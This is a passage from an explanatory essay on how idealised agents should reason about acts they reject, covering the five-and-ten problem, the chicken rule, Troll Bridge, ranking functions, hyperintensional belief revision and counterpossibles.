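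The same post jokingly recommends the rule to people, so that anyone in a park who concludes that they would definitely not jump into the lake has to jump. The rule carries a serious risk, because a reasoner that sometimes makes mistakes could wrongly "prove" that it will not do something terrible, and then do it.

The rule also distorts what the agent imagines about the act it rejects. An agent with the rule takes the $10, but arithmetic does not prove that it leaves the $5, so it can suppose without contradiction that it takes the $5. Its program would take the $5 only if its proofs had gone wrong, so the agent is imagining a world in which arithmetic is inconsistent.

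In the Troll Bridge puzzle, which Demski discusses in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, this leads to a loss. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. If it crosses only because its proof system is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

1. Suppose the agent can prove "if I cross, I get −10".
2. Then staying looks better, so it would cross only if the chicken rule made it cross, which requires a proof that it does not cross.
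3. In that case its proof system would be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge.
4. So if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem it is provable, and the agent stays where it is.

If the agent had simply crossed, the bridge would have held.

### Letting the agent doubt its program

One way to give the impossible act a finite rank is to stop treating the agent's knowledge of itself as beyond revision. That a certain program outputs "take 5" may be a theorem, but that the agent runs this program, and runs it correctly, is an ordinary fact about the world. Suppose the agent ranks the possibilities like this:

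| Possibility | Act | Rank | Rank given "take 10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program is mine and runs correctly | Take 5 | 0 | Excluded |
| A fault makes my hand take the other note | Take 10 | 2 | 0 |
| I misread the code, and my real program takes the $10 | Take 10 | 4 | 2 |

The conditional ranks are defined again, but supposing the act now makes the agent believe that it has malfunctioned. In the banknote case, this belief is harmless as long as malfunctions are unrelated to forgery. In the cosmic-ray case, it stops the agent from taking a good path, unless the agent supposes the act by intervention.

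If misreading the code had the lower rank, the agent would imagine having a different program. Benson-Tilsen points out that this method gives correct values when the payoff depends only on the act, because the agent can ask what any program that takes the $10 would earn. He sets the method aside because he wants to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves and work out what their own output implies about what the copies do.

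Meulemans and colleagues build this sort of inference into their theory of games. When an agent considers an act to which it gives probability 0, it concludes that it is not in the "universe" it believed in, where a universe includes the agent's own behaviour. It then uses its other hypotheses to predict the result. They show that mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even though each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. A player who considers defecting may infer that it is in a universe where the other defects too. An agent choosing between banknotes could similarly infer that it is in a universe full of forgeries.

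An agent might be so sure of its program that no ordinary evidence would change its mind. *Ordinal Conditional Functions for Nearly Counterfactual Revision* (Hunter 2016) handles such cases with infinite ranks like those Spohn allowed in 1988, and groups them into levels that begin at ω, ω·2 and so on. In Hunter's example, a dog's owner disbelieves to degree 10 that the dog is overweight and to degree ω that it can fly. Five reports of strength 2 that the dog is overweight would end the first disbelief, but no finite number of such reports that it can fly would end the second. The owner can still accept that if the dog could fly, it would have hollow bones. Hunter represents this by changing ranks only at the levels where flying dogs occur.

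The order in which the agent learns things now matters, because changing the order of addition can change a sum that includes an infinite number. For example, ω + 3 is greater than ω, but 3 + ω equals ω. Hunter adds the ranks that represent new information to the right of the old ones. Suppose the agent with the sound ranking learns with firmness ω that it takes the $5. "Take 10 and genuine" goes from 2 to 2 + ω, and "take 10 and worthless" goes from 5 to 5 + ω. Both sums equal ω, so the agent loses its expectation about the note. If the agent is already that sure of its act when it learns "genuine" with firmness 3, the two ranks become ω and ω + 3, and it keeps the expectation. Under this rule, an agent should form its opinion of the note after it becomes sure of its act, or form it again afterwards.

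Hunter ranks only logically possible states, such as one in which a dog flies. His method suits an agent that is extremely sure which program it has, but the method gives no rank to a state in which that same program outputs "take 10".

### Ranking sentences and impossible worlds

Another approach accepts that the act is impossible and gives it a finite rank anyway. An agent might try this by ranking sentences directly, without mentioning worlds. In *Ranking Functions and Rankings on Languages*, Huber gives a good reason to start from sentences. He strongly disbelieves that one can buy a bottle of Schilcher, an Austrian wine, for less than a euro, but he doesn't know enough about wine to list all the possibilities.

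Huber's axioms, however, give every contradiction rank ∞ and give logically equivalent sentences the same rank. He also proves that, under a mild condition, a ranking of the sentences in a countable language always comes from some ranking of possible worlds. Moving from worlds to sentences therefore makes no room for impossible acts unless the agent also gives up some of the laws. Suppose "take 10" is a contradiction and the agent nevertheless keeps the sound ranking's numbers, with "take 10" at 2 and "worthless" at 3. Three laws fail:

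| Law | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Contradictions have infinite rank. | "Take 10" is a contradiction with rank 2. |
| Logically equivalent sentences have the same rank. | "Take 10 and genuine" and "take 10 and worthless" are both contradictions, so they are equivalent, but their ranks are 2 and 5. |
| If A implies B, the rank of B is no higher than the rank of A. | "Take 10" implies everything, including "worthless", which has rank 3. |

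If the agent keeps the second law, "genuine" and "worthless" have the same rank given the act, so it cannot compare the outcomes. Without the third law, the agent's beliefs no longer include everything that follows from them, and this closure was one of the main attractions of ranking theory.

Adding impossible worlds has the same effect. The agent can assign rank 2 to a world in which it takes the $10 and the note is genuine, and rank 5 to one in which it takes the $10 and the note is worthless. Subtracting 2 from each gives conditional ranks of 0 and 3, as before. But a designer has to decide which sentences are true in each of these worlds, because the usual rules for "and" and "not" need not hold there.

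A theory is hyperintensional if it can treat logically equivalent sentences differently. Berto (2018), in *Simple Hyperintensional Belief Revision*, drops three of the AGM postulates: Closure, Extensionality and the collapse that follows a contradictory input. People do not satisfy these postulates either. For example, they may revise their beliefs differently on hearing that they have a 60 per cent chance of succeeding than on hearing that they have a 40 per cent chance of failing.

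Berto uses only possible worlds and adds a condition about subject matter. After revising by A, an agent believes B if B is true in all the most plausible A-worlds and B is only about things that A is about. If A is impossible, there are no A-worlds, so the first condition holds for every B. If "I take the $10" is impossible, an agent that supposes it believes both that it takes the note and that it does not. It has no belief about whether the note is genuine, because that is a different subject. If it instead supposes "I take the $10, which is either genuine or worthless", it believes both that the note is genuine and that the note is worthless. The second condition confines the contradictions to the subject of the supposition, which is the subject the agent needs to know about.

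*Dynamic Hyperintensional Belief Revision* (2021) extends this work to agents that do not know every truth they could discover by reasoning alone, such as what a given program outputs. *A Semantics for Hyperintensional Belief Revision Based on Information Bases* (Bozdag 2022) replaces worlds with situations, which can be incomplete or contradictory. One situation could contain "my program takes the $5", "I take the $10" and "the $10 note is genuine". A preference order determines which information the agent believes, and its beliefs must be consistent even when its information is not.

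Bozdag's agents lose closure and can treat equivalent sentences differently, but they can still reason in steps. By the rule called cut, if B follows from A, and C follows from A and B together, then C follows from A alone. By cautious monotony, if B and C both follow from A, then C also follows from A and B together. Neither rule requires the agent to prefer the information that the note is genuine.

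Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, try to keep more of logic by sorting impossibilities into layers. On the standard theory, every conditional with an impossible condition is true. If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured, and equally they would not have been. Huang and Wen want to say that some of these conditionals are false without giving up logic more often than necessary. They distinguish:

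- worlds that are possible in the ordinary sense;
- worlds that break a necessary truth about the nature of things but obey classical logic, such as one where gold has atomic number 50;
- anti-logical worlds, where each sentence can be true or false regardless of the others.

A logically possible supposition leads only to worlds that obey classical logic, so we can still infer that gold with a different atomic number would be a metal, if our chemistry supports it. Only a logically impossible supposition can lead to an anti-logical world. A stronger version of the system requires every supposition to lead to at least one world, so that an impossible supposition does not make every conditional with that antecedent true.

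This helps the agent if it can put a world where its program outputs "take 10" in the middle layer, because that world violates arithmetic but not the logic of "and" and "not". The agent could then keep reasoning about the note. If the world instead belongs in the anti-logical layer, almost nothing follows from supposing the act, and "the note is genuine" is true there only if someone has stipulated it.

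Huang and Wen adopt the philosopher Daniel Nolan's condition that any possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible one. The condition is natural, but it means that an agent supposing "I take the $10" will again imagine a malfunction. A world in which a fault moves the agent's hand is possible, so it is closer than an impossible world in which the program runs correctly and outputs "take 10". To avoid imagining the fault, the agent has to suppose that its program outputs "take 10", which happens in no possible world.

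### Ranking what the agent has not yet deduced

The agent may also be unable to know that the act is impossible. *Logical Uncertainty*, an Alignment Forum entry, gives the example of the googolth digit of π. Mathematics determines whether the digit is odd, but someone who has not calculated it can reasonably give "odd" a probability of one half. Similarly, an agent that has not worked out what its program does can give "my program takes the $10" a finite rank. Its worlds are the cases it has not yet ruled out, and some of them may be impossible without the agent knowing which.

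Such an agent lacks logical omniscience. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) distinguishes several forms of omniscience, including knowing everything that one's knowledge implies, knowing all logical truths, and knowing whatever is equivalent to something one knows. A realistic model must drop enough of these to allow ignorance but keep enough for the agent to reason.

Ranks work well in this kind of case. Suppose an agent expects to take the $10. It believes "I take the larger sum" to degree 2 and "10 exceeds 5" to degree 4. If it treats the two as independent, it disbelieves to degree 6 that both are false. The agent then supposes that it takes the $5.

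| I take the larger sum | 10 exceeds 5 | Rank | Rank given "take 5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0 | Excluded |
| False | True | 2 | 0 |
| True | False | 4 | 2 |
| False | False | 6 | Excluded |

The supposition excludes the first case, because an agent that took the larger sum would have taken the $10. It also excludes the last case, because if 5 were the larger sum and the agent did not take the larger sum, it would have taken the $10. An agent that has not yet noticed this gives the last case a conditional rank of 4. Whether or not it has noticed, the agent gives up its belief that it takes the larger sum and still believes to degree 2 that 10 exceeds 5.

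Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 for the two beliefs give a similar answer. On the supposition, the probability that the agent took the smaller sum is about 0.990, and the probability that 10 does not exceed 5 is about 0.0098.

This resolves the informal version of the five-and-ten puzzle, in which the agent let a belief about its habits override an arithmetic fact. If the ranks 2 and 4 were swapped, the agent in the table would make the same mistake.

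One explanation, that the agent takes the smaller sum, holds in some possible worlds, but the other, that 10 is no greater than 5, holds only in impossible ones. If the agent ranked only possible worlds, its belief that 10 exceeds 5 would be infinitely firm, and the supposition would not change that. Including impossible worlds makes little practical difference here because the first explanation is possible. But if the agent proves that its program always takes the larger sum, both explanations become impossible, and what it expects depends on how it ranks the two impossibilities.

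Relying on ignorance also works only until the agent deduces what its program does. The rejected act then gets infinite rank, so the agent has to compare its options before that point. The finite version of the chicken rule guarantees this for agents that search for proofs in order of length. The rule doesn't help an agent that wonders after deliberating whether it chose well, unless the agent kept its earlier ranks.

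### Which impossibility is nearer

Suppose the agent's program makes it take the $10 if 17 × 23 is even and the $5 otherwise. The product is 391, so it takes the $5. To imagine the program taking the $10, the agent could suppose that 391 is even, that 17 × 23 is 392, or that the program takes the $10 when the product is odd. Each supposition contradicts a different truth and may affect other truths differently. If 391 is even, it is unclear which other numbers are even too, or whether $10 is still twice $5. Logic does not rank these suppositions, because each one implies every statement.

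In some fields, mathematics does supply an answer. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, considers what would follow if an algorithm could decide which formulas of logic are valid, which no algorithm can. It is true that an algorithm could then also decide whether any given program eventually halts, but false that one could decide every question in arithmetic. Computability theory supports these verdicts because it studies what one could compute given a solution to an unsolvable problem. In effect, it treats the solution as an extra input and leaves the rest of mathematics unchanged.

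A designer could treat the program's output in the same way, as an input that the agent can vary while the value of the note stays fixed. This gives the right answer for banknotes, but the designer must still decide which other facts depend on the output. A copy of the program should presumably change its output too. It is harder to say what a slightly different program would do, or what a predictor would do if it had only studied the agent's past choices.

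Demski now doubts that there is a single correct procedure. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* compares counterfactuals to probability theory, which made progress by asking what makes a set of probabilities coherent and leaving open which probabilities are right. On this subjective view, many different counterfactual expectations are acceptable, and theorists should look for the few conditions that rational ones must meet. One condition is that if an agent expects B to follow from an act, and B does not happen when the agent performs the act, the expectation was wrong, so the agent can test an expectation by performing the act.

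That condition alone is too weak, as Demski shows with a small version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. On a physical hypothesis, the opaque box's contents stay the same whatever the agent does, while on a logical hypothesis they match its choice.

| What the agent is sure it will do | Physical: one box | Physical: both | Logical: one box | Logical: both |
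|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $10 | $11 | $10 | $1 |
| Take both boxes | $0 | $1 | $10 | $1 |

In each row, the hypotheses disagree only about the act the agent is sure it will not take. An agent that takes one box and finds $10 may keep believing forever that it would have received $11 by taking both.

Demski therefore wants a stronger condition, that an agent's counterfactual expectations match its conditional expectations. He argues that if they differ, someone can offer the agent a series of bets on which it is sure to lose. But if an agent computes its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones, they also incorporate whatever it can prove about its acts, so it fails at Troll Bridge.

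He avoids the problem by keeping the counterfactual and conditional expectations separate, even though they are in fact equal. Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing the bridge is 10, and that proofs do not automatically change it. Even supposing it has proved "if I cross, I get −10", the agent would still cross because it expects 10. Step 2 of the Troll Bridge argument then fails, so Löb's theorem yields no proof that crossing is bad. Nothing lowers the conditional expectation either, and both expectations are 10.

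An agent with ranks could copy this by storing κ(worthless | take 10) directly instead of calculating it by subtraction. The stored value would still be 3 even after the agent proved that it takes the $5. Like the agents that rank impossible worlds, it would have to refrain from drawing some conclusions that follow from what it knows. Demski warns that if counterfactuals must obey too many basic laws of logic, impossible suppositions become undefinable again.

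Demski has not constructed expectations that meet all these demands. One of his proposals uses bets that are void if the agent does not perform the act, but these bets do not respond to proofs about the act. The proposal would probably still need the chicken rule. He also suggests that people could supply some of the missing feedback by flagging expectations that seem badly wrong, such as a belief that a good banknote would be worthless.
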